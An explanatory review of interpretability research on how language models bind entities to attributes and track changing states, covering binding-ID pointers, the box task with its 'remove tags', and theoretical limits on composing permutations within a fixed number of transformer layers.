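If the story also says that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's, Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee, while Carla still has no belief about the bottle. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a *visibility lookback*, in which it forms an ID for the relation between the two characters at the sentence that states it. One copy of the ID stays there as an address, and another goes to later tokens as a pointer.

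They tested this by patching from a story where the character in the question could see the other character into one where they could not, and checking whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of tokens did. A lookback would produce this pattern, since changing only the address or only the pointer stops them from matching.

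The content of the payload is less certain. When the experimenters blocked attention to earlier sentences, the results suggested that the payload includes the ordering ID of the character being observed, but the stories had only two characters, which is too few to be sure.

#### How far the result extends

The accuracies below show which models could do the task at all:

| Model | Neither character sees the other | The text says who sees whom |
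|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Prakash and colleagues studied only the three models that scored above 0.8 in both conditions. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly, and patching gave similar results in all three models. With three characters, containers and drinks, the models could still answer when nobody saw anybody else, but none reliably handled statements about who saw whom. The account therefore explains how these models succeed on very simple stories but may not explain why they fail on slightly harder ones.

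Preliminary evidence suggests that Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses the same steps on BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories. But different directions carried the information, so a tool built to read pointers in one kind of story might not work in another.

### Three kinds of pointer

When there are only two characters, the labels "first" and "second" are enough to find the item bound to either one. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups of bound items and found that models combine three kinds of pointer. The *positional* mechanism uses the group's place in the list. The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question, such as a person's name, to find the item bound to it. The *reflexive* mechanism uses a direct reference to the answer.

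On an ordinary text, all three lead to the same item. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts like this one:

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

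They then patched the last token's activations from the second text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The second text's question is about its second pair, so a positional pointer leads to the second item of the original, jam. A lexical pointer contains "Ann" and leads to ale. A reflexive pointer leads to pie, the item it refers to. If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

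#### Why a model needs the reflexive mechanism

The reflexive mechanism retrieves the answer through a reference to the answer itself. This is useful because a lexical search can fail when the answer appears before the item named in the question, since each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it reads "tea", so it cannot store "tea" at "Tim". When a question asks who loves tea, a lexical search for a person marked with "tea" finds nothing.

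The model can look back from "tea" to "Tim" and store a reference to "Tim" at "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this reference, carries it to the last token and uses it to find "Tim". The layers where each signal acts are consistent with this extra retrieval step. In Gemma-2-2B-it, the reflexive signal at the list items had its effect in layers 6 to 12, while the positional and lexical signals had theirs in layers 12 to 19.

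In the test with Ann and Tim, an answer of "pie" could mean that the patch carried the word itself rather than a reference to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by giving Ann "cod" in the second text, a food that does not appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier activations therefore held a reference that works only if the item is somewhere in the text.

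Another experiment blocked attention in the same model. When the answer came first in its group, stopping the question word from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention reduced accuracy to 6 percent. When the answer came later, stopping the question word from attending to any of the items left accuracy at 90 percent. The model can therefore get a lexical pointer from the question word alone, but it has to get a reflexive pointer from the list.

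#### What happens in the middle of a list

With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined Gemma-2-2B-it's answers when the patch pointed to the first or last group. When the patch pointed to a group in the middle, position explained only about 20 percent of the answers. Many of the others matched none of the three predictions but were close to the positional one, as if the model represented the place in the list only roughly. Neighbouring groups were also harder to distinguish with probes on the activations in the middle of the list than at the ends, and the difficulty grew with the length of the list.

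The lexical and reflexive mechanisms have more influence in the middle. How much each contributes depends on the answer's position in its group. The reflexive mechanism dominates when the answer comes first, the lexical one dominates when it comes last, and both contribute when it is between two other items.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran only two of the ten tasks on all nine models, and ran all ten only on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-it. In the Qwen family, the positional mechanism was stronger in larger models.

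#### Combining the three in one formula

To test whether these mechanisms are enough to predict the model's behaviour, the experimenters gave each possible answer a score. For the item in group $i$, it is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also get some of the score. Its width depends on the place in the list:

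$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. The other two terms each add a weight to a single item, since $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example with Ann and Tim, $i_P = 2$, $i_L = 1$ and $i_R = 3$. Jam gets the peak of the bell curve, ale gets the lexical weight plus some of the curve, and pie gets the reflexive weight plus some of the curve. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

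Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights to Gemma-2-2B-it on a task about musicians, their genres and their instruments. They covered all 8,000 combinations of the three pointers in a list of 20, with 150 patches for each. They fitted the formula on 70 percent of the combinations and used the rest for validation and testing. The scores below compare predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the answer's three possible positions in its group. A score of 1 means the probabilities are identical.

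| Prediction | Similarity to the model's output |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| Bell curve for position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

Assuming an exact position does worse than a uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one item, which is often wrong. Blurring the position raises the score from 0.44 to 0.76, and the other two mechanisms account for the rest of the gap to 0.95. The formula also leaves out some interactions. For example, the lexical signal gets stronger when it points to a group near the one the positional signal points to, and weaker when it points to a group near the reflexive signal's.

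All these figures come from runs where the experimenters made the pointers disagree. The 20 percent figure therefore reflects which pointer the model follows when they conflict, and is weak evidence of how often it makes mistakes. When the experimenters made the positional pointer agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave the item both pointed to.

### Order of mention and token position

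A positional mechanism is compatible with the "position independence" that Feng and Steinhardt found in LLaMA models. Their test changed only the *token position*, while the positional mechanism uses the *order of mention*. Joe is the second person in the list however many words come before him.

Prakash and colleagues (2024) found some direct evidence for this distinction in LLaMA-7B. They patched the Position Transmitters from texts with added material and counted how often the model named the object that would be correct if the added material did not change the position. The model did so in 35 percent of cases with filler at the start of the text and 38 percent with extra words between the object and its box. It did so in only 25 percent with an extra object and box at the start, and 20 percent when the text mentioned three extra boxes before the relevant one. These differences suggest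 that the signal reflects a count of boxes or pairs and is largely unaffected by other words, though none of the percentages is high.

The length of the lists matters too. Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs, too few for the order signal to blur in the middle of the list. One of their results also suggests that the lexical mechanism was weak in their texts. The model linked Alice to a country patched in from a text about someone else, which it should not have done if it had been searching for a country marked with Alice's name.

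### Filler text and errors in long contexts

Because real documents rarely list facts one after another, Gur-Arieh and colleagues retested Gemma-2-2B-it on a box task with filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The balance of the mechanisms hardly changed until the text was more than about ten times its original length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional mechanism gained some influence, even though its signal became more blurred. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the model kept almost no usable order information about the first half of the list, except for the first group, but kept more about the second half.

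They suggest this might explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long context, an effect known as "lost in the middle". In their account, a model normally uses the lexical mechanism to correct an imprecise estimate of position. When a long text weakens the lexical signal, the model relies more on position and picks a neighbouring item.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The filler experiment used one small model and measured how it resolves conflicts between pointers, not its errors on normal text. The weak region also covers nearly the whole first half of the list, so it only roughly matches a dip in the middle.

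### Training a model to rely on content

If order becomes unreliable in long lists, a model that matches by content should handle them better. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing to Generalize* that training on images can have this effect. They had noticed that Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images, scored 76.0 percent on a text-only retrieval task, while the text model it was built from scored 62.6 percent.

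To find out why, they trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on texts that describe coloured shapes and link each shape to an item. The model had to name the item that goes with a given colour. If the circle is red and goes with item A, the answer for "red" is item A. The model learned to answer perfectly with up to eight shapes but averaged only 37.2 percent on longer lists. They then replaced the descriptions with pictures and continued training, later mixing text back in. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 percent, even though they never showed it more than eight shapes.

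Images take up many tokens, so part of the gain could come from training the network on a wider range of token positions. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues trained another version on text with meaningless tokens inserted between the shapes. It reached 57.5 percent, so a wider range of positions helps but does not explain the whole gain. Combining images with inserted tokens gave 83.6 percent.

Buzeta and colleagues then applied the patching method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. In its final layer, the text-only network relied almost entirely on position. After training on images, it relied mainly on the lexical mechanism, which they call "symbolic" because it also applies to pictures. They argue that this happens because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its location doesn't help the network find the answer, and the network has to match colours and shapes by what they are.

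Probes supported this account. In the text-only network, they recovered little information about a shape's colour from the activations at that shape. The network had apparently been matching positions in the two lists without linking "red" to "circle". In the image-trained networks, probes could recover the colour from the activations at the shape. Some of these networks used the colour to find the item and others used the shape, depending on the image encoder and the random starting weights.

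In all three generations of released Qwen models tested, the ratio of lexical to positional influence was higher in the version that accepts images. It rose from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5 and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. The first two differences are small, and the versions may differ in more than their exposure to images, so the main evidence that images cause the shift comes from the small transformer.

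## How a model handles objects that are added, removed or moved

A binding can go out of date. If the watch starts in Box 2 and a later sentence moves it to Box 5, a model that only matches the watch to its original box will give the wrong answer. Most of the evidence on how pretrained models handle such changes in ordinary English comes from one family of puzzles, called the box task.

### The box task

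In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) generated texts about seven boxes and 100 everyday objects. Each text lists what the boxes hold and then gives up to 12 operations, which put an object into a box, remove one, or move one between boxes. The text ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains", and the model has to name exactly the objects in that box, in any order.

They left out any operation that empties a whole box, because "empty Box 3" would reveal the contents of Box 3 regardless of earlier operations. Each operation affects at most two boxes, so a model can get many answers right by copying the opening list. They therefore reported accuracy separately by how many operations had affected the queried box. The baseline was fairly strong because it guessed only from objects that had appeared in the same clause as the box.

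Of the models in Kim and Schuster's main comparison, only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 consistently beat this baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. After seven operations on a box, GPT-3.5 listed the contents correctly more than 25 percent of the time. GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening list. Every GPT-3.5 version they tried outperformed the GPT-3 versions, including a GPT-3.5 version trained without human feedback. The GPT-3.5 models had all trained on large amounts of code, so Kim and Schuster suggested that models learn to track state from code, since it is hard to continue a program correctly without tracking the values of its variables.

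OpenAI had published little about how these models differed, so in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared open models with versions of the same models trained further on code. The code versions did clearly better for Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B, but the gains were small for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B.

Extra training on mathematics made little difference. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama 34B trained further on mathematics, scored 47.9 percent on boxes affected by at least one operation, against 45.5 percent for Code Llama. FLoat-7B, the arithmetic model, had outperformed LLaMA-7B on boxes that never change. On boxes that did change, it scored 5.9 percent against LLaMA's 4.3 and neither beat the baseline, so a better retrieval circuit evidently isn't enough to handle changes.

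Code Llama trained on 500 billion extra tokens and DeepSeek-Coder on 2 trillion, far more than the mathematics tokens any of the mathematics models received. The comparison is good evidence that code training helps, but this difference in quantity makes it weaker evidence that code helps more than the same amount of other training.

The box task's format may also favour models that know code. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue that the task resembles running a program more than reading. They wrote short stories in which people carry objects from place to place, and checked whether a model gave the right final location a higher probability than a wrong one. Pythia models reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, scored 89.6 percent, while people scored 79.3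 percent on a similar multiple-choice version.

This test is easier than the box task because the model only has to rank the right place for one object above the alternatives, rather than list everything in a box. The human participants also had only 40 seconds to read each story. The result shows that a model that fails the box task may still have some ability to follow objects through a story, but I would not conclude that small models can do what GPT-3 could not.

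### Early probes of entity states

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, which predates the box task, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for changing states inside two models, BART and T5. Each text in one set lists the coloured liquids in seven beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers tested whether a linear probe could read each beaker's contents after each instruction from the activations at the words that first described that beaker.

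On T5, the probe was right for 75.5 percent of beakers and recovered the complete state 14.3 percent of the time. Assuming that nothing had changed would give 62.7 percent and zero. The encodings of the opening words can reflect later instructions because every token in the encoders of BART and T5 can attend to later tokens, unlike in left-to-right models.

Li and colleagues (2021) also tested whether the models use this information. They took two texts with the same opening list, one in which the first beaker is drained and one in which the second is drained. They then copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first. If these activations carry the state, the model should behave as if both beakers were empty. After this change, 75.4 percent of the instructions T5 generated next were consistent with both being empty, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for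 the two unaltered texts.

Kim and Schuster later reanalysed the probing results and found that 87.6 percent of the cases were trivial, because the beaker either had the same contents as at the start or was empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction like "drain the fourth beaker". The probe was right on 86.8 percent of the trivial cases and only 3.1 percent of the others. The copying experiment is similarly limited because it transferred only the fact that a beaker was empty. These results are decent evidence that the models register when a beaker becomes empty, but not that they work out the effect of several changes.

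### Four hypotheses about when updating happens

Tang and colleagues returned to the question with the box task and left-to-right models, mainly CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They set out four hypotheses, the first two about tokens and the last two about layers:

- **H1:** The model updates the state of every box as it reads, so one vector near the end of the text encodes the whole state, whatever the question.
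- **H2:** The model gathers information about a box only when the question names it.
- **H3:** At the last token, the model applies the changes to that box one after another, in successive layers.
- **H4:** At the last token, the model combines the changes in parallel.

The results from the CodeLlama-13B probes already described support H2 over H1. Accuracy was below 0.3 for the whole state and near 0.9 for the box in the question. Llama-3.1-70B gave the same pattern. Other probes were used successfully to identify which objects the text had mentioned anywhere, so the last token carries information about the objects in the other boxes, but not sorted by box.

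A model could still keep a running state in pieces, storing the latest contents of each box where the text last changed it. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the box number in each operation to read what that box held so far. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes reached 88 percent accuracy on mentioned objects, but a probe can score well on accuracy by answering "absent" nearly every time. These probes found only 29 percent of the objects that were in the box, and only 13 percent of the objects they reported were there. At the last token before the answer, the figures were 63 and 57 percent, so the box's contents are much easier to read there, though the probes still made many errors.

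To decide between H3 and H4, which differ on whether the model applies changes one by one or in parallel, they trained probes at the last token to read earlier contents of the box in the question, such as what it held before the latest operation. If the model applied changes one by one, older states should be easiest to read in earlier layers. Instead, older and final states became readable in roughly the same layers, and the older ones less accurately. This is expected if the model processes changes in parallel, because the older contents overlap with the final ones and a probe can use the overlap. By contrast, the small models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained on rearrangements combine changes across layers.

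Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information from across the text in parallel, once it knows which box matters.

#### Related evidence from arithmetic and swaps

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found something similar when Llama-3-8B solves sums such as 42 + 20 + 15 without writing out any steps. A model could add the first two numbers at the second number's token and carry the subtotal forward. To test whether this is necessary, they replaced the activations at each token, through almost the first half of the layers, with averages over sums that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. This preserves the information that the token is, say, 20 in an addition problem, but removes information from the other numbers.

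After that, they let only the last token read from the others, and only for two layers. The restricted model still solved 99.5 percent of the sums that the full model could solve, so Llama-3-8B can do the whole calculation at the last token. The unrestricted model may still compute subtotals earlier, but the calculation doesn't require it.

For swaps, Oh and Demberg describe the update as a change of address. Suppose that Box R and the rabbit have binding ID 0, while Box S and the sock have binding ID 1. After a swap, the model can leave the stored pairs alone and redirect the lookup:

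$$\rho(0) = 1, \qquad \rho(1) = 0, \qquad \rho(k) = k \text{ for every other box}$$

A question about Box R then leads to ID 1, and so to the sock. In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg shifted the ID in the attention queries at the last token. The heads' strongest attention moved to the other pair in 47 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for a random shift. Shifting the IDs in both the queries and the keys mostly cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads match query IDs to key IDs. The matching was weaker in Gemma-3-12B, and in two Llama models most of the effect came from the keys.

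The model does part of the update before it reads the question. Patching the full stop after the swap sentence affected the answer about the box of interest, but did not transfer the new contents of all three boxes.

### Putting an object into a box

"Put the watch into Box 1" creates a new binding, much as "the watch is in Box 1" would. Tang and colleagues used path patching to find the attention heads that process each kind of sentence in CodeLlama-13B, and in both cases found four groups like those in the LLaMA-7B retrieval circuit. The two circuits shared a fair number of heads in the groups that act at the last token, but few in the groups that act at the box numbers. Even so, the heads that first tie an object to its box were largely interchangeable between the circuits.

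The two circuits also use the same directions in the activations to pass on an object's position, whether the object was there at the start or added later. In one text, the apple starts in Box 1 and the jade in Box 2, and later sentences put the map in Box 3 and the photo in Box 1. Asked about Box 1, the model should name the apple and the photo. The experimenters replaced the last token's activations with those from a text where the objects to be named were the second in the opening list and the first to be added. In the middle layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the jade and the map, which held those positions in the original text.

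This account explains the first object the model names better than it explains the full answer. When a text added objects to a box that already held some, CodeLlama-13B named a correct object first 91 percent of the time but gave the full contents only 19 percent of the time. It tended to list either the original objects or the new ones, and rarely both.

### Removing an object

Removal is harder to study because success means that a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues compared CodeLlama-13B's scores for the next word with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0". The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but the apple's score rose least, so the apple fell in the ranking.

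The apple also fell relative to the others when the sentence removed it from a box that the question was *not* about. This effect was weaker but statistically clear, and most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested showed it too. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B showed it even though the paper classes them as having no code pretraining, so code training is probably not the cause.

#### Finding the remove tag

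Tang and colleagues suspected that the model marks a removed object with a *remove tag*, which later makes the model less likely to name it. To look for this tag, they trained a three-way probe for each of the 700 object-box pairs. At a given token, each probe classified the object as never having been in the box, currently in it, or removed. They trained separate probes on the object's name and on the box number in each sentence.

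A probe could read the status of an object-box pair at both the object's name and the box number, most clearly around layers 5 to 10. The signal at the box number was more informative, because by then the model has read both the object and the box. However, it weakened as the text got longer, while the signal at the object's name stayed fairly steady. The tags did not accumulate from one sentence to the next, and probing for the status of every pair mentioned so far worked little better than guessing.

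#### Erasing it

A readable tag may have no effect on the answer, so the next step was to delete it. If the rows of $W$ are the probe's weights for its three labels and $h$ is the activation, the standard way to erase what the probe reads is

$$h' = h - W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W h$$

The new vector satisfies $Wh' = 0$, so the probe can no longer use it to distinguish the labels. The rest of the activation is unchanged. Tang and colleagues did this one layer at a time. For each operation, they used 100 texts that the model had answered correctly.

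Erasing the signal at the object's name in early layers made the model name the removed object again. Erasing the signal at the box number had no effect on removals, even when done across many layers at once. Pushing the activation towards "is there" had no effect either. So the model has a signal at the box number that could identify which box lost the apple, but it relies on a signal at the word "apple" that seems to encode only "removed". Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

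For sentences that put an object in a box, the erasure worked best at the box number. In a few early layers, it made the model omit the added object but still name the original ones. This fits the idea that adding an object creates an ordinary binding to a box.

It is still unknown how the remove tag reaches the answer. Patching the removal sentence to test whether the tag travels as a position changed at most about 15 percent of answers as predicted. Tang and colleagues also found hints of a box-specific mechanism, since removing an object from the box in question lowers its rank more than removing it from another box, but this mechanism seems too weak to override the general suppression.

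### Moving an object

The model appears to treat "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" as a removal plus an addition. It puts a remove tag on the apple and an "exists" signal at the number of the destination box. Erasing the tag at "apple" makes the model name the apple in Box 0 again, and erasing the signal at the destination makes it leave the apple out of Box 1. Both box numbers come after the word "apple", so at that word the model has no information about which box will lose the apple and which will gain it.

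If the remove tag suppresses the apple everywhere, it should suppress it in Box 1 too, yet the model still reports the apple there. A strong enough signal at the destination presumably outweighs the tag, but the experiments do not establish how the two combine.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

In the original box task, no object appears in two places at once. Removing the apple from the world and removing it from its box therefore give the same answer, and the benchmark cannot distinguish them. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text that do, with 300 examples of each:

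- **A removal that should do nothing.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **The same object in two boxes.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
- **An object that comes back.** The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

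A model that relies on a general remove tag should wrongly leave out the hat, the pill and the peach. The failure rates below show how often the model made this mistake. The repair rates show how often erasing the tag at the most effective layer brought the object back, counting only texts where the model had failed.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B: failed | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failed | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
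|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal that should do nothing | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object removed and put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The two-pills case is the clearest evidence because its instructions are unambiguous. By contrast, an instruction to remove a hat from a box that never held it looks like a mistake, and a reader might reasonably assume that the writer meant Box 3. In the two-pills case, the larger model still fails about a quarter of the time. Erasing the tag fixes nearly three quarters of these failures in both models, which strongly supports the view that the tag is their main cause.

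Erasing the tag repaired only 24 percent of CodeLlama-13B's failures on the peach, probably because the model also has to work out that the "put" came after the "remove", and deleting a tag doesn't provide that information. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed here, so its 50 percent repair rate comes from a handful of texts. Because it succeeds so often, it must also have some mechanism besides the tag that lets a later addition override an earlier removal. That mechanism works far less reliably in CodeLlama-13B.

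Even where erasure works well, it is not a practical fix, because the experimenters already knew which texts the model had got wrong and which word to edit. Erasing every remove tag would make the model treat objects that really had been removed as still present.

### What the linear probes could have missed

The case against a running state depends heavily on probes that failed to find one. Each whole-state probe is trained to read facts, such as where the apple is, from a single vector. But a model with binding IDs may store one ID at "apple" and a matching one at "Box 4". A weighted sum of either vector's entries can't recover the match, because it is a relation between the two vectors. The propositional probes of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt compare activations at two tokens for this reason. Such a probe, trained on texts with changes, would be a fairer test of whether the model keeps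 updated pairs spread across the text.

The probes for the running contents of each box also read only the final layer, while the remove tags are clearest in much lower layers. A partial state could therefore exist in the early layers and disappear by the final one. This is less likely because the three-way probe did not find accumulated tags. Oh and Demberg's patching evidence also makes it less likely, since patching works whatever form the information takes, although their main experiments involved three boxes and one swap.

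I'm more worried about the models' low accuracy. The probing experiments gave them no instructions or worked examples. In that format, after one operation on the box, CodeLlama-13B listed its contents correctly 5 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 29 percent, partly because they rarely said that an empty box contained nothing. With two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B reached 91 percent. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting the layer-by-layer analysis to texts that the models had answered correctly. But they also found that examples in the prompt changed some of the removal effects in CodeLlama-13B, so Llama-3.1-70B may also use a somewhat different method with examples than without them.

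Every operation in these texts names the object it affects, which makes the task easier. Kim and Schuster also wrote a version with operations like "Move contents of Box 2 to Box 5", which don't name the objects being moved. To answer a question about Box 5, a model can't rely only on the sentences that mention Box 5. It also has to work out what Box 2 held at the time of the move, which may depend on an earlier transfer from yet another box. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on this version, but its lead shrank quickly as changes accumulated. T5 was nearly perfect when Kim and Schuster trained and tested it on the ordinary task, but slightly less accurate when the training and test texts both included these operations. Almost all its errors on those texts came on examples that depended on the operations.

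## How a transformer combines a long sequence of changes

The *permutation task* is the easiest way to study changes that don't name the objects they move. A few objects stand in a row, each step rearranges them by position ("swap the first and second objects"), and the model has to give the resulting order. Because no step names an object, the model can't answer by searching the text for an object's last mention. Three objects can be rearranged in 6 ways, a set called $S_3$, and five objects in 120 ways, a set called $S_5$.

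Many ordinary tracking problems contain the five-object permutation task. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of five people who each hold a coin and trade with one another. Anyone who can always work out who has which coin, after any number of trades, has solved the permutation task. The same is true of tracking a chess board when the record gives only the start and end square of each move. The paper gives a series of 12 moves that swaps two pieces and leaves the rest of the board unchanged.

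Conversely, a 1986 theorem by David Barrington, which Li and colleagues cite, implies that many other tracking problems can be rewritten as five-object permutations. Examples are simulating a machine with a fixed number of states and evaluating a true-or-false formula. A system that solved the five-object task at every length could therefore solve these problems after a simple translation. However, the theorem is about the problems' difficulty and does not imply that a model uses the same mechanism for boxes as for permutations.

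### Eight changes in three rounds

Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE and the text reports eight swaps of positions: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 4, 3 and 5, 1 and 2, 2 and 5, 3 and 4. Applying them one at a time takes eight rounds:

BACDE → BCADE → BCAED → ECABD → ECDBA → CEDBA → CADBE → CABDE

An *associative scan* needs only three. It combines neighbouring changes in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. This works because two changes can be merged into one without knowing the order of the letters they will be applied to. In the table, each result is the order the merged change would produce from ABCDE.

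| Round | Changes merged | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | BCADE, EBCAD, BAEDC, AEDCB |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | ECABD, BCDEA |
| 3 | 1–8 | CABDE |

For example, BCDEA in the second round means "move the first object to the end". Applying this to ECABD gives CABDE, the same answer as before.

The merges within a round do not depend on each other, so a computer can do them all at once. Each round halves the number of changes that remain, so 100 changes take 7 rounds and 1,000 take 10. The scan may regroup the changes but not reorder them. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives BCADE, while the reverse order gives CABDE.

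A transformer could in principle do one round per layer. Each token would use attention to fetch the merged change from a token further back and combine it with its own.

### The limit for a fixed number of layers

The scan needs more rounds for longer sequences, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, suggests that no cleverer method avoids this mismatch. The argument goes as follows:

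1. A *threshold gate* outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of such gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length.
2. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that circuits of this kind can reproduce whatever a fixed-depth transformer computes. Their proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length.
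3. The class $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains the problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve when the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Composing permutations of five objects is in this class, because merging two of them is a lookup in a fixed table and a balanced tree of merges has logarithmic depth. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) gives a short proof of this kind for the 60 permutations that take an even number of swaps.
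4. Barrington's theorem shows that five-object composition is *complete* for $\mathsf{NC}^1$, which means that a very simple translation turns any other problem in the class into it.
5. If a $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit could solve five-object composition at every length, it could therefore solve everything in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, and the two classes would be equal. If they are not equal, no transformer of this kind with a fixed number of layers can solve the task at every length.

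A transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length can solve it, as theoretical work cited by Li and colleagues shows.

The argument does not apply to three objects, because rearranging them is like turning or flipping a triangle. The final order depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even and on the net number of turns, ignoring full circles. A turn made while the triangle is face down counts backwards. Threshold circuits can do both kinds of counting in a fixed number of layers. A set of permutations is *solvable*, roughly, if it breaks down into a fixed number of such counters. $S_5$ is the smallest full set of permutations that is not solvable.

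Step 5 depends on the conjecture that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are different, which still appears to be open even though AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) said that proving strong limits on general $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits was a central open problem. In November, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) still called the separation a standard conjecture. The proof of VP ≠ VNP that month concerned circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include these two.

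The result also depends on numerical precision. A transformer that uses constant precision and rounds after every operation falls within a smaller class called $\mathsf{AC}^0$, according to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026). Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that $\mathsf{AC}^0$ circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. For these transformers, the limit on five-object composition therefore does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

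None of this explains why a particular model fails on a particular sequence. At one round per layer, a 12-layer transformer could in principle combine $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ changes. If such a model fails after 50, its training is a more likely cause than the theoretical limit. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* also cautions that the limit does not establish what causes errors on finite inputs. The limit applies only to computation within the layers, since writing out intermediate orders as text gives a model more steps.

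### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues worked out what traces four algorithms would leave in a transformer's activations:

- The *sequential* algorithm applies one change per layer, so the order after the fifth change is ready at about layer 5.
- The *parallel* algorithm computes the order after any number of changes in a fixed number of layers. The turn-and-flip method for three objects is an example. If the conjecture above is true, no such algorithm exists for five objects.
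- The *associative* algorithm is the scan. After layer $l$, each token holds the combined effect of the latest $2^l$ changes, or of all the changes so far if there are fewer.
- The *parity-associative* algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders. It then uses a scan to choose among the rest.

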